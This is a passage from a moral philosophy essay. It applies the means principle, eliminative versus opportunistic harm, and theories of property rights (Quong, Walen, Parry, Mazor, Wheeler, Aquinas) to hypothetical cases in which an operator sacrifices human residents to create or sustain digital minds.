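Nye, who thinks Quinn's approach is promising, draws a broader principle from another of his papers. On this principle, it is hard to justify benefiting some people by bringing about events that harm others, even if those others have no role in the plan. Nye admits that this would remove the difference between terror bombing and tactical bombing. It would also make Heat about as hard to justify as Scan, because the computation that benefits the minds also kills the residents. Treating Heat more leniently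 than Scan therefore requires Quinn's narrower idea or something like it.

### Is it less bad to remove people than to exploit them?

Quinn divides direct agency into opportunistic agency, in which the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and eliminative agency, in which the agent removes an obstacle or difficulty the victim presents. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would have been glad to find nobody there. The terror bomber would not have been, because he needs people to bomb. The operator in Scan is opportunistic because it could not build its minds if the settlement were empty, while the operator in Clearance is eliminative. If Seizure is direct agency at all, it is closer to the opportunistic kind, because the operator benefits from the residents having stored power.

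Quinn tentatively suggested that opportunistic harm is harder to justify than eliminative harm. An opportunistic agent gets something from his victims that he could not have had without them, and so treats them as if they were available for his purposes, whereas an eliminative agent gets only what he would have had if they had never been there. According to *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants* (Walen, 2017), the standard view is that eliminative killing is easier to justify.

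In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) compares cases in which an innocent bystander stands between a murderer and his intended victim. If the victim has a powerful gun, he can shoot the murderer through the bystander, whose death is then a side effect. If he has a weak gun, he must first shoot the bystander to get her out of the way, which is eliminative killing. If he has only a knife, he can stab her and hide behind her body, which is using her. McMahan thinks that shooting her out of the way is harder to justify than shooting through her, and that using her body is worse than either. By the same reasoning, Clearance would be harder to justify than Heat and easier to justify than Scan.

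But McMahan thinks that even shooting through the bystander is wrong if it saves only one life. He says the same about an innocent hiker blocking a narrow public bridge that someone must cross to escape a murderer. The fugitive may not shake her off the bridge, even though he would have been glad to find it empty. The common power supply in Clearance is like the public bridge, since the residents have as much right to use it as anyone else.

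The residents have done even less than the hiker to make themselves a legitimate target. She blocks a man's only escape, so he will die if she stays where she is, whereas nobody dies if the residents go on heating their homes. Eliminative killing seems easiest to excuse when the victim is a threat. Helen Frowe, whose view McMahan disputes, argues that even an innocent person who is about to kill someone has a duty to accept some harm to herself to prevent it, but the residents are not about to kill anyone. The argument for removing them would be stronger if the minds already existed and would die without the power. But the residents would then be in the hiker's position, and McMahan thinks it would be wrong to kill her to save one person.

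Jonathan Quong's view makes the line between the two kinds of agency less clear. McMahan reports that Quong thinks a man who shoots through the bystander exploits her, because he uses the space that she occupies and has a right to. Frowe and Michael Otsuka reject this view. If Quong is right, and if people who already depend on a common supply have a claim to keep using it, the operator in Clearance both removes the residents and uses something that belongs to them. Clearance would then be almost as bad as Scan.

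Even if eliminative killing is less bad, it could endanger many more people. The operator in Scan needs only enough brains to build the first digital minds, and can then copy them as often as it likes without scanning anyone else. But every living person uses energy, so in a shortage anyone who shares an energy supply with digital minds is an obstacle to running more of them. Invaders who kill the people of a valley to farm their land are also removing an obstacle, and few people would think this much better than killing them for their organs.

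## Why might using a person be worse than harming a bystander?

The operator in Scan can deny that it intended ten deaths, but it still needed ten brains. Some philosophers think this need is what makes such an act so hard to justify, whatever the agent intended. Their view, the means principle, concerns how an agent brings about a good result, and it can be stated without reference to intention.

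### A constraint on causes

In *The Means Principle*, the legal theorist Larry Alexander holds that we may not achieve good results by using other people's bodies, labour, talents or rightful resources without their consent. On his view, an agent's beliefs or intentions can affect how much we should blame her, but not whether her act is permissible.

This avoids several problems with the doctrine of double effect. A hateful operator doesn't use the residents in Heat any more than a kind one does, and software that runs the scanner in Scan still uses people's brains. It also doesn't matter whether the operator in Scan intended the deaths or only the scans.

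The philosopher Jonathan Quong gives a more exact version in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), which Jonathan Parry examines in *The Scope of the Means Principle*. According to Quong, it is wrong to harm someone in pursuit of a goal if this involves using that person's body, or anything else to which that person has "a rightful prior claim". He makes exceptions for victims who have consented to the harm or have a duty to suffer it. On his test, an agent uses someone as a means if the act could not have succeeded in the absence of that person and their rightful property.

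The operator in Scan fails this test, because an empty settlement would contain no brains to scan. The operators in Coolant and Heat pass. Their operations would work just as well if nobody lived nearby, so neither operator uses the residents. Whether the operator in Seizure passes depends on the part of the test about property, which the next section discusses.

Clearance also passes. The operator's goal is to run the minds, and that would have been easier if the settlement had been empty, because the operator would have had the whole power supply to itself. It couldn't then have killed any residents, but this doesn't change the result, because killing them isn't its goal.

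The means principle and the doctrine of double effect therefore give different results for Clearance. Under the doctrine, it is wrong because the operator intends the deaths as a means, while under Quong's test it belongs with Heat. This does not make Clearance permissible, because the residents still have an ordinary right not to be killed, and the operator would need a very good reason to override it. But the residents lack the stricter protection against being used, unless drawing on the common supply gives them a rightful prior claim to some of it.

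This gap could matter in Quong's own theory. He thinks people are allowed to give extra weight to their own interests, so someone may sometimes kill an innocent person to save her own life. The means principle is supposed to limit this permission. If digital minds have the same permission, minds that would otherwise be shut down might be allowed to kill a resident to free up power, though they would not be allowed to put her in a scanner.

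### What is wrong with using people?

Quong's test helps identify when someone is using another person, but it doesn't explain why that is worse than killing a bystander. Many explanations start from Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Kant thought that it is always wrong to treat someone merely as a means. Nozick relied on the same idea when he wrote that people may not be sacrificed or used for other ends without their consent.

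The word "merely" is needed because we use people harmlessly all the time, as when we ask a stranger what time it is. But harming a person as a means may not always involve treating that person *merely* as a means. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, imagines a villain who will kill ten children unless you slap the innocent man next to you. If you slap him, you use him, but you needn't think that he exists for your purposes. You can believe that he has a right not to be slapped, that the children's lives override it, and that you owe him an apology. You could have the same attitude if the villain had only demanded a slapping movement and the man's face had been in the way.

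The operators in Scan and Heat could also have the same attitude to the residents. Both could regret the deaths and accept that the residents have rights. The cases don't differ in consent either, because nobody in Scan or Heat agreed to die.

Victor Tadros explains the means principle by comparing using people with coercing them. In *Response to Blumenson* (2015), he agrees with Nozick that there is a constraint on compelling some people to provide for others. As Steinhoff describes the argument, Tadros thinks each of us has a right to choose our own ends, even if they aren't the best ones from an impartial point of view. An operator who forced a resident into the scanner at gunpoint would make her serve an end she had not chosen. Putting her there while she was asleep would bypass her choices altogether, which Tadros thinks is wrong for a closely related reason.

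On this account, someone who harms a person as a means must show that the victim consented or had an enforceable duty to bear that harm for that goal, but if the harm is a side effect, they need only show that it is proportionate to the goal. The operator in Scan, unlike the one in Heat, would have to argue that the residents had a duty to die for the minds.

Unlike Alexander and Quong, Tadros makes intention part of the principle. As Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives* describes his view, an agent uses someone by forming a plan in which that person serves as a tool.

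Steinhoff replies that Tadros requires bystanders to serve other people's ends too. Tadros thinks the man on the side track in Trolley may not stop the driver from turning. Suppose a resident in Heat could reach the switch that shuts down the data centre. If running the minds is justified and she is in the same position as the man on the track, she must leave the switch alone and die. A duty not to interfere differs from a duty to climb into a scanner, but she loses just as much by obeying it, and it serves an end she didn't choose.

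Steinhoff also complains that philosophers compare cases that differ in too many ways. Pushing a man off a bridge involves grabbing him, frightening him and making him fall, none of which happens to the man on the side track. In a more closely matched pair of cases, two drivers each use a car to shove an unconscious person off a bridge. One wants the body to reserve a parking space below, and the other wants to park where the person is lying. Steinhoff finds neither act worse than the other.

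The parking example is not a clean test, because Quong counts using the space someone occupies as using that person, and the second driver wants that space. Steinhoff's other pair of cases, which involves a robot, is harder to answer, and we can adapt it to the data centre. Suppose that starting the computers always sets off a faulty robot, which carries ten residents to a scanner that kills them. Nobody needs the scans, so the deaths are a side effect. This does not seem much easier to justify than Scan. Some of the apparent difference between Scan and Heat may therefore arise because only one of the operators seizes people.

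On Parry's reading, Ketan Ramakrishnan's paper "Treating People as Tools" (2016) argues that five people have a weaker claim to rescue if saving them requires using someone's body. The same reasoning would make the minds' claims weaker in Scan than in Heat, which might explain why a million minds would not automatically outweigh ten residents. But according to Joe Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Ramakrishnan worries that his account treats the causal structure of a situation as important in itself, when on reflection it doesn't seem to be.

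### Walen's restricting claims

In *Transcending the Means Principle*, Alec Walen (2014) tries to explain both why a bystander's claim against harm might be weaker than we would expect and why the claim of someone who would be used is so strong. He calls a claim restricting if respecting it would stop an agent from doing what she could permissibly have done if the claimant had been absent. According to his restricting claims principle, such claims are substantially weaker than others, because only respecting them leaves other people worse off than if the claimant had been absent.

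In Heat, the operator could have run the minds without hurting anyone if the settlement had been empty. If the residents' claim not to be killed prevails, the operator must not run the minds, and the minds lose something they would have had if the residents had never lived there. Walen compares this to a negative externality, meaning a harm that one person's activity imposes on others. The residents have done nothing wrong, but he thinks it would be unfair if their claim were so strong that others had to bear any loss, however large, because of their presence.

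In Scan, an empty settlement would have been no use to the operator. If the residents' claim succeeds and nobody scans them, the minds are no worse off than if the residents had never existed, so there is no reason to weaken the claim.

Walen's argument is the most promising of the explanations, but it fits the six cases less well than it fits Trolley. Unlike the five people on the track, the million minds do not exist yet. If the operator in Heat holds back, it is therefore hard to name anyone except the operator who is worse off because of the residents. Even if it would be good to create the minds, it doesn't follow that anyone would lose anything if they were never created. The argument works much better for minds that are already running and that the operator would have to shut down to keep the residents safe.

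### Has the bystander lost any less?

A resident who dies of heat loses as much as one who dies in a scanner. Steinhoff makes this objection to Walen: "Broke is broke, and dead is dead." If what matters is that people have their own lives to lead, both operators deprive their victims of that. Steinhoff even suggests that the side-effect death might be worse, since people often think it especially bad to die in vain.

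Carlsmith develops a similar objection, mainly against the distinction between killing people and letting them die, though he thinks it probably extends to the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. He argues that if such a distinction matters in itself, it should reflect something the victim has reason to care about. A resident would have no reason to spend her savings to ensure that she was killed by heat rather than by a scanner. She might prefer not to be wronged, but Carlsmith thinks it would be circular to use that preference to explain why one death wrongs her more.

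On Walen's account, death is equally bad for the person in the scanner and the bystander, but the two differ in what others would have to give up to respect their claims. So the equality of their losses doesn't refute him.

But the losses on the other side are equal too. Suppose a million existing minds will shut down unless the operator scans the residents or, in another case, runs a computer whose heat will kill the residents. If the operator refuses, the minds lose the same lives in either case. They have no more reason than the residents to care which case they are in. Walen has to say that it matters whether the minds would have survived if the residents had never existed, but neither group has an obvious interest in that comparison.

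Some philosophers would reply that people have an interest in their moral status, that is, in what it is permissible to do to them, as well as in what actually happens to them. Parry attributes this idea to Kamm, Thomas Nagel and Quinn. A resident whom nobody ever harms could still value rules that do not make her body available whenever it would be useful to enough other minds. But she could also value rules that don't let a data centre kill her with its heat. The appeal to status supports the means principle only if protection from being used matters more to her than protection from the heat, or if protecting her from the heat would burden everyone else too much. Walen argues something close to the latter.

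### The trouble with imagining people absent

Walen's original principle and Quong's test both depend on what would happen if the victim were absent. This can give the wrong answer when the victim's presence helps the agent by accident. In one version of Trolley, the switch works only because there is a man on the side track. The trolley kills him just as it does in the original case, but the agent could not have saved the five without him. Gerhard Øverland, who developed a view similar to Walen's, accepts that turning the trolley in this version is as hard to justify as pushing a man in front of it. Most people would see this implication as a reason to reject the view.

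The same thing could easily happen at the data centre. Suppose the power company would have disconnected the line years ago if nobody had lived in the settlement. The operator in Heat could not then have run the minds if the residents had not been there. By Quong's test, the operator therefore uses the residents, although the heat kills them in the same way as before and their deaths are no more useful. An old decision by the power company should not turn Heat into a case like Scan.

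Walen (2016), in *The Restricting Claims Principle Revisited*, gives up the comparison with absence and asks whether the patient's claim concerns something the agent needs to use. He calls the things an agent may use her toolkit. Walen (2021), in *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology*, explains the reasoning in two stages, which we can apply to existing minds that the operator might save:

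1. Settle what is in the toolkit. People have property claims that keep their bodies and belongings out of it. Those who need help have what Walen calls empowering claims, which can put something into it if the cost to the owner is small.
2. Settle what the agent may do with the toolkit. At this stage, people who would be harmed have claims against the harm, and people who need help have claims to receive it. All of these are restricting claims. A claim not to be killed is somewhat stronger than a claim to be saved, but not by so much that several claims to be saved could never outweigh it.

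In Heat, the operator already has its computers and power, so the case starts at the second stage. The residents' claims not to be killed compete with the minds' claims to be rescued, and with a million minds the residents may well lose. In Scan, the operator can use the residents' brains only if the minds' empowering claims add those brains to the toolkit. These claims might succeed if a scan were as harmless as a photograph, but they fail because it is fatal. The case never reaches the second stage because the operator has no way to save the minds.

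Digital minds may not need to be autonomous to have restricting and empowering claims. Walen thinks that animals have both kinds of claims because of their welfare, though he also thinks that people may use animals as a means because animals lack autonomy. But animals already exist, and the revised principle gives no more reason than the original to think that a mind nobody has created has a claim to be created.

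The revised principle gives a better answer about the power line. The operator needs the line, but the residents do not own it, so their claims are still restricting. *A critique of some recent victim-centered theories of nonconsequentialism* (2020), by S. Matthew Liao and Christian Barry, argues that theories like Walen's have counterintuitive implications in many cases. In one, an agent can reach five people only by driving over a man trapped in her path. Walen now agrees that she may not do it, and the revised principle explains why. She needs the ground he occupies, whereas the driver in Trolley needs only the junction where the tracks divide. Heat would likewise become harder to justify if the operator could cool its computers only by piping the heat through the residents' homes.

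Steinhoff argues that the toolkit doesn't solve the original problem. In one of Walen's cases, the weight of a man on the side track sends a signal that keeps the trolley off a third track, where it would kill ten people. Walen thinks an agent may turn the trolley towards this man to save five. In the Loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and only the collision with a man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Walen thinks this man can object that he is not in the agent's toolkit. But the first man could make the same objection, since turning the trolley would be pointless without his weight on the track.

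Walen's later work suggests an answer. He holds that the strength of a person's claim over something depends on the harm tightly connected with its use. To test whether a harm is tightly connected, he imagines that one person is used and another is harmed. When a man's weight sends a signal, the trolley could hit someone else, so using his weight does not in itself harm him. In Loop, the man who stops the trolley has to be the man it hits. Scan is like Loop, because the operator cannot scan one resident's brain and destroy another's instead.

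A more basic objection is that the toolkit assumes what Walen wants to explain. He says that the operator may not scan the residents because their brains are not available for its use, which sounds like the means principle in different words. Walen replies that people can pursue their own ends only if they divide up the world's resources, including their bodies, and that this division must come before any question about how they use their shares. Steinhoff answers that heat destroys a resident's body as surely as a scanner does. That is true, but if our claims against side effects were as strong as our claims over our bodies, we could do much less with what is ours. This argument gives a reason to treat the two kinds of claim differently, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to decide between ten lives and a million.

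### Using people by leaving them to die

An agent can also use people without touching them. In a case that Parry adapts from Tadros, a trolley is about to paralyse five people. Billy has slipped on the ice and is sliding into its path, where his body will slow it down. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him slide so that he will save the five. Parry thinks letting him slide for this reason is as bad as pushing him.

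Quong holds that failing to save someone violates the means principle only if that person has a right to rescue. He needs some such limit to handle an example from Ramakrishnan. Archibald and five other people have a deadly virus, and Waldo has enough medicine either for Archibald or for the five. Archibald's legs happen to be holding open the door to the room where the five are, so Waldo could not reach them if Archibald were absent. It still seems fine for Waldo to treat the five. Quong says that Waldo does not harm Archibald and that Archibald has no right to the medicine.

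Parry argues that this would excuse Sarah as well. Suppose there were two trolleys, one heading for the five and one for a man called Timmy, and Sarah could stop only one. She may save the five, and she owes Timmy no compensation, which suggests that he had no right to rescue. The interests of the five count against Billy's in the same way. The only relevant difference is that Sarah would be using Billy, so this must help to explain why he has a right to rescue. Quong therefore cannot settle who has that right before applying the means principle.

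Suppose that ten residents have fallen through the ice on a lake. The operator could easily pull them out, but leaves them there so that it can build minds from their frozen brains. Quong accepts that people have a right to easy rescue. If the minds would be new, he can condemn the operator's choice, because minds that do not exist are in no danger that could cancel the residents' right. But if a million existing minds will shut down without the scans, those minds' claims seem to cancel that right, just as the claims of the five cancel Timmy's. Quong's principle would then provide no objection to leaving the residents in the water.

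In *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs*, Ferzan (2018) considers a sleeping man whose body will stop a trolley from killing five people. She argues that the five are not entitled to use him as a shield, so he may get up, and others may wake or move him. By the same reasoning, someone who pulled the residents out of the lake would not wrong the minds, even if the minds then shut down. This explains why a rescue is permissible, but not why the operator must attempt one.

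Parry also describes a version in which Sarah would lose her arm if she caught Billy. She is willing to lose it and reaches out, but then she sees the five and lets him slide so that his body will stop the trolley. Parry thinks Sarah acts wrongly, although she could permissibly have held back to save her arm. She lets Billy slide in both cases, so the difference must come from her reason. McMahan's case of a passer-by who withholds first aid so that doctors can use the victim's organs supports the same conclusion. If Parry and McMahan are right, a purely causal test cannot cover every case of using people.

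Alexander and Quinn disagree, and think that declining a rescue nobody could have demanded of you never violates the constraint. Walen's discussion of a bystander who turns a trolley only to kill an enemy offers a possible compromise. He thinks the killing may be permissible but that acting on such a reason is a separate and lesser wrong. In the lake case, this would mean that if the rescue would have been such a burden that the operator was free to refuse it, leaving the residents in order to scan them is wrong, but less seriously wrong than Scan.

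## Does taking a person's property use that person as a means?

The operator in Seizure takes the residents' stored power but never touches anyone. If the means principle protects only people's bodies, the operator has not used the residents as a means, and their deaths are a side effect, like the deaths in Heat. If the principle also protects what people own, the operator has used the residents as a means, as in Scan.

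It matters whether a principle against using people as a means covers their property as well as their bodies. An operator producing digital welfare seldom needs anyone's brain but always needs power, hardware and money, so a principle that protected only bodies would rarely constrain the operator.

### Quong's case for including property

Quong's version of the principle covers anything over which a person has a rightful prior claim. He supports this with two cases that Parry sets out in *The Scope of the Means Principle*. In Driftwood, Albert and Betty are drowning, and a piece of driftwood can hold only one of them. Albert swims faster and reaches it first, so he lives and Betty drowns. In Life Jacket, Betty is wearing a life jacket that she bought with her fair share of resources. Albert, who will drown without one, takes it from her, and she drowns. Albert seems to act permissibly in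 Driftwood and wrongly in Life Jacket. Quong thinks the cases differ because the jacket was Betty's, and that taking it is the same kind of wrong as pushing someone in front of a trolley.

Quong's explanation starts from distributive justice, the part of morality concerned with how much of the world each person should control. A person's fair share includes her body and her rightful holdings. Quong thinks the purpose of giving people these shares is to stop others from treating a share's usefulness as a reason to take it. On this view, the operator may not treat the minds' need for power as a reason to empty the residents' batteries, just as it may not treat the minds' need for scans as a reason to destroy the residents' brains. Seizing the power also fails his counterfactual test, because the operator could not run the minds without the residents' stored power.

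Quong protects only possessions to which the owner has a rightful claim, not merely a legal one, so someone who had hoarded most of a town's fuel might have no rightful claim to all of it. He also accepts a duty to rescue others when the burden of doing so is reasonable, which limits what owners may refuse. Neither qualification helps the operator, because one winter's heating is not an excessive share and the duty to rescue does not require anyone to freeze to death.

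### Taking, depriving and using

Someone can take a thing without harming its owner. Suppose a hospital keeps an old brain scan of a resident, and the operator copies the file without permission and builds a mind from it. The resident still has her scan and her health. She may object that nobody asked her, but Quong's principle forbids only harmful use, so it applies only if the copying makes her worse off in some way. Such cases could be common with digital minds, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

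Electricity is different, because power that runs a computer can't also heat a house. The residents in Seizure die because they lose the power, whatever the operator does with it. Suppose instead that their batteries give off radio interference that would crash the operator's hardware, so the operator destroys the batteries from a distance. The residents still freeze, but this operator passes Quong's test because it hasn't used the batteries and would have been glad if there had been none.

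Using someone's property can also lead to harm when the owner does not miss it. In Parry's Trolley Tool case, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people only by using Barry's wrench, and Barry is standing on the side track. The trolley hits and kills Barry, as it would have if the bystander had used her own wrench.

Quong's principle forbids the bystander to use the wrench and the operator to drain the batteries, but it doesn't forbid destroying the batteries. This division seems wrong, because destroying the batteries is nearly as bad as draining them, while borrowing a wrench is a small matter. Quong can reply that the residents still have an ordinary right that nobody destroy their property or kill them. But an ordinary right is more easily outweighed, so a million minds might justify destroying the batteries but not draining them. It would be odd if wasting the power made the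 operator's action easier to justify.

Seizure therefore seems wrong mostly because the operator deprives people of something they need to stay alive. McMahan's revised definition of direct agency may capture this better than Quong's test, since it covers an agent who intends to affect people in a way that she believes will cause them serious harm. The operator might answer that it wants only to have the power, not to leave the residents without it. Those aims can be separated when someone copies a file, because the owner keeps the original, but taking power from a battery removes it from the battery.

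### The trouble with Barry's wrench

Trolley Tool is awkward for Quong because most people think the bystander may use the wrench. Even some philosophers who extend the means principle to property try to make an exception for this case. Parry reports that Quong makes no exception, and holds that using Barry's wrench to turn the trolley towards him is as hard to justify as pushing him in front of it.

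Parry's own counterexample is harder to accept. In Three-Track Trolley, fifteen people are in danger and there are two side tracks. The bystander can use Barry's wrench to turn the trolley towards Barry, or use a tree branch that nobody owns to turn it towards three other people. If one side-effect death is acceptable to save five people, three should be acceptable to save fifteen. But the bystander may not use the wrench, so the only permissible way to save the fifteen is to kill three people instead of one.

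The same thing could happen at the data centre. Suppose the operator can direct its waste heat towards a house with one resident or a house with three, and that directing it towards the one requires using a valve handle that this resident owns. If the digital minds' welfare could justify killing three people as a side effect, Quong's principle would require the operator to kill the three rather than the one, so two more people would die because of who owned the handle.

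Parry raises two general objections based on such cases. The first is that if people have an interest in their moral status, other people's purchases should not be able to make that status less secure. When Barry buys a wrench, he makes it harder to justify killing him and easier to justify killing the three people on the other track, who had no say in the purchase. The second objection is that people who own much more than others would also have stronger protection against harm, while poorer people's protection would depend on what richer people buy.

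Seizure and Clearance illustrate the complaint about inequality. On Quong's principle, the battery owners in Seizure have the strict protection against being used, but the residents in Clearance may lack it because they draw on a common supply. Yet the two groups may need heat equally and differ only in whether they could afford batteries. If digital minds, or the companies that run them, came to own most of the world's wealth, a principle that protects people through their property would mainly protect those minds and companies.

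Quong thinks we should first work out what belongs to whom and then apply the means principle. Parry thinks the two questions affect each other. He imagines two worlds with the same property system, one where the means principle covers only bodies and another where it also covers possessions. Ownership has more moral force in the second world and gives other people more grounds for complaint, so a distribution that is fair in the first might be unfair in the second. People in the second world might need to limit inequality more strictly or give owners weaker rights, for example by denying Barry the right to withhold his wrench. If Parry is right, we cannot decide who owns the stored power without considering what ownership would allow people to do to each other.

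Quong answered this and two other critiques in *The Morality of Defensive Force: Replies to Christie, Hecht, and Parry* (2023). His defenders can, however, use other versions of the principle to distinguish Barry's wrench from Betty's life jacket.

### Property that keeps its owner alive

In Walen's Drug Owner case, a doctor could save five patients with a drug, but the whole supply belongs to a man who needs all of it to live. Walen thinks taking the drug is about as clearly impermissible as toppling a man into the path of a trolley. But he agrees with Liao and Barry that a bystander may use a tool belonging to the man on the side track.

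Walen distinguishes the tool case from the drug case by asking, as he does about Loop, whether the agent could use one person's property while someone else suffered the serious harm. In the tool case, the trolley could hit a different man while the tool's owner only went without it for a minute. This is impossible in the drug case, because the person who loses the drug is the one who dies. In another version of the tool case, the man on the track needs his tool at that moment to open an oxygen tank. Walen then treats the tool like the drug, unless the bystander can return it in time.

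Seizure is like Drug Owner because the person who loses the stored power is the one who freezes. If the operator could refill the batteries before the first frost, taking the power would be more like borrowing the tool. The valve handle is also no longer a problem, because its owner doesn't need it to stay alive. He can still object that the heat will kill him, but the three residents in the other house can make the same objection.

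Drug Owner is also a problem for the view that the means principle covers only bodies. The doctor does not touch Bryson, and his death does not help her patients. If his death is only a side effect of saving five people, it is hard to see why taking the drug is impermissible if a driver is permitted to turn a trolley. Walen raises this objection to views that judge such cases by whether the agent intends a death.

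His account works less well for the destroyed batteries. An operator who destroys them does not need them for anything, so the residents seem to have only the weaker claim he gives bystanders. A better principle would protect the things people need to stay alive, whether an operator wants to use them or get rid of them.

### The body-income puzzle

It is less clear whether taking possessions other than necessities is like taking part of a person. Mazor (2019), in *Income Redistribution, Body-Part Redistribution, and Respect for the Separateness of Persons*, calls this the body-income puzzle. In one of his cases, Rich is an excellent farmer with a high income, while Poor cannot farm intensively and barely gets by. A fifth of Rich's income would give Poor a minimally flourishing life. In the other case, Healthy has two good kidneys, and Sick, whose kidneys have failed, could have a minimally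 flourishing life with one of them. Most people think the state should tax Rich but should not take Healthy's kidney, although Poor and Sick are equally badly off.

According to Mazor, Robert Nozick and Cécile Fabre both deny that there is a principled difference between taking a person's property and taking parts of their body. Nozick concludes that the state may not tax Rich to help Poor. If he is right, even a modest tax for the benefit of digital minds would be objectionable in the same way as taking organs. Fabre concludes that the state may tax Rich and, at least in principle, may also take some spare body parts for people who need them badly enough. Her conclusion would still do little to justify the operator's action in Seizure, because she wants redistribution to secure minimally flourishing lives and the residents would lose theirs.

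In *Natural Property Rights as Body Rights*, Wheeler (1980) argues for Nozick's side of the puzzle. He starts from each person's exclusive right to use and move their own body, and asks what that right depends on. It cannot depend on feeling, since a person with a paralysed leg still has a right to the leg. It does not depend on need either, because we have a right to a spare kidney. A person who left her artificial arm on a dresser overnight would still own it.

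Wheeler next points out that things can become part of a body. Someone who eats an unowned apple turns it into flesh, and someone who builds a leg out of unwanted scrap has as much right to it as to a leg that grew. Wheeler extends this step by step, treating clothes as artificial fur, a house as an artificial shell, and money as material for more artificial body parts. Since he finds nowhere to draw a line, he concludes that "Your property is your body." He therefore regards theft, taxation and disembowelment as different forms of the same kind of violation. He adds that turning an Arctic dweller's clothes to dust would kill him as effectively as destroying his brain, a case that closely resembles Seizure.

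The lack of a sharp line between body and property proves less than Wheeler thinks. He argues that a person either has a right or lacks it, so a right can cover one thing but not another only if the two differ in some morally significant way. But he also accepts that violating some rights is worse than violating others. His argument could therefore show that rights protect both a coat and an arm without showing that they protect both equally. The Arctic coat matters so much because its owner will die without it, and that reason doesn't apply to his tenth coat.

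Wheeler's view would protect digital minds too. He writes that if we were agents made of wires and electric motors, we would have the same rights over our metal and plastic parts as we now have over our flesh. An existing digital mind could then claim the computer it runs on as its body, and a human who took the computer for other work would be doing something like what the operator does in Scan. But a mind could add hardware far more easily than a human can grow. Parry imagines a world in which rich people can buy bodies many times larger than those of the poor, and suggests that the means principle should not cover every harmful use of such bodies. By the same reasoning, a digital mind would not gain strict protection for a whole data centre by spreading itself across it.

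### How strong are rights over possessions?

A common answer to the puzzle is that people own their bodies but not their incomes, because income depends on natural resources, trade and public services. Mazor replies that bodies depend on these too, since we build them from food. Another answer is that losing a kidney is worse for a person than losing money. But Gary Becker and Julio Jorge Elias estimated that someone earning $35,000 a year would sell a kidney for $15,200. A 20% tax on an income of $100,000 would cost a million dollars over fifty years. Mazor doubts that any reasonable correction to the estimate would close the gap, yet taking the kidney still seems worse than collecting the tax.

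Mazor instead adapts an idea from the legal scholar Margaret Radin. He thinks body and labour income both belong to a personal domain that others may not simply treat as a common resource, but that some rights within the domain are stronger than others. A right's strength depends largely on how much violating it would affect what makes someone the particular person she is. Rich can choose which plans to give up when he pays his tax, and will probably keep those he cares about most. Healthy would need surgery and weeks of recovery, and would be left with a scar and a higher risk of mental illness. Some rights in the domain give way to one person's moderate need. The strongest can withstand another person's need for lifesaving help, though they are not absolute. Mazor thinks we may force the only survivor of a pandemic to give a drop of blood if studying it would save a billion people.

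Mazor compares taking a kidney with taking a moderate part of someone's income. His measure gives a different result for the stored electricity that residents need to heat their homes through the winter. This electricity is even less personal than money, since nobody cares which electricity heats the house. But the residents will die without it, and death ends every plan and relationship that makes them who they are. By Mazor's measure, emptying their batteries is therefore a graver violation than taking a kidney from each of them.

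A principle that protects only people's bodies does not cover Seizure, where the operator kills the residents without touching their bodies. *A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership* (Taylor, 2004) derives self-ownership from a universal duty not to interfere physically with other people. The resulting rights let people use their own bodies, exclude others from them and transfer control of them, but unlike Nozick's version they include no right to labour income. Taylor shows that one can consistently give bodies strong protection and leave possessions to other principles. Those other principles would have to be strong to deal with Seizure, because the residents die.

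### Property as a convention

Others think the comparison with bodies is mistaken. People are born with bodies, but they own batteries only because society has rules about ownership. David Hume thought such rules were conventions that people adopt because everyone benefits. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* that taxes are among the rules that determine what people own, so a fair tax does not take what was already theirs. Allan Gibbard, whose view Wheeler opposes, holds that everyone begins with an equal right to use everything. On his view, clearing and planting a field cannot remove other people's right to use it without their consent, so property needs a social justification and has limits.

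On this view, a society could redirect resources to digital minds without using anyone as a means. Suppose a law passed years earlier gave a tenth of all newly generated electricity to a fund for such minds. An operator who drew on the fund would not be taking anything that belonged to the residents. They might have less than they would under another law, but that is also true of people who pay a fair tax.

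Wheeler answers that laws cannot create or abolish basic rights. If a majority votes to kill someone, the killing still violates his rights, and the society is unjust. This is plausible for killing but less so for the details of ownership. Few people would think a legislature violated anyone's natural rights by shortening the term of a patent.

Even so, an operator could not excuse Seizure by having the law changed the day before. A property system has to be justified to the people who live under it, and the residents could reasonably reject a rule that took their only heating in winter. Mazor's Two-Kidney Tax case shows how a rule about income can be objectionable even if income is a matter of convention. The tax takes all the labour income of anyone who has two healthy kidneys, and a woman called Healthy gives up a kidney to avoid it. The state has not touched her, but the tax seems clearly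 wrong.

A minimum guarantee would rule out both the tax and the sudden change in the law. Michael Otsuka proposes guaranteeing people enough external resources that necessity never forces them to sacrifice "life, limb, or labour" for others. Mazor doubts this is enough, because a state could let people with two kidneys keep just enough income for necessities and still put unacceptable pressure on them. But the guarantee would cover the stored power in Seizure. Above such a minimum, a society has much more freedom to decide what people own, especially if it announces the rules early enough for people to plan around them.

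### Aquinas on need and theft

Aquinas also thought that human law divides up property, but in his article on stealing through need, he argues that material things exist to meet human needs and that no human arrangement can cancel this purpose. Whatever people have in excess is therefore owed, by natural law, to the poor. Owners may usually choose whom to help, because the same goods cannot help everyone. But when need is urgent, he does not consider taking to be theft, properly speaking, provided the danger is obvious and there is no other remedy.

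For Aquinas, the taking is not theft, not even excusable theft. In Quong's terms, the owner's claim to the surplus has lapsed, so the person who takes it does not use her as a means. A starving man may therefore take bread from a full barn, but this argument does not cover the residents in Seizure, who have no surplus.

A digital mind facing deletion might try to claim the exception. If losing power would erase it permanently, and a neighbour had power to spare, its danger would be much like the starving man's. But if someone could save the mind to a disk and restart it later, there would be another remedy. A long interruption might still be bad for the mind, for example if everyone it knew died in the meantime, but it would not be the immediate danger Aquinas meant.

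It is also uncertain whether he would have counted a digital mind among those for whom material things exist. He thought animals, because they lack reason, exist for humans to use. He might therefore have grouped a digital mind that could reason with humans, but he would have grouped one that could only feel pleasure and pain with animals. So assuming that digital minds have welfare is not enough to bring them all under his exception. Someone who thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs has grounds to extend the exception further than he did.

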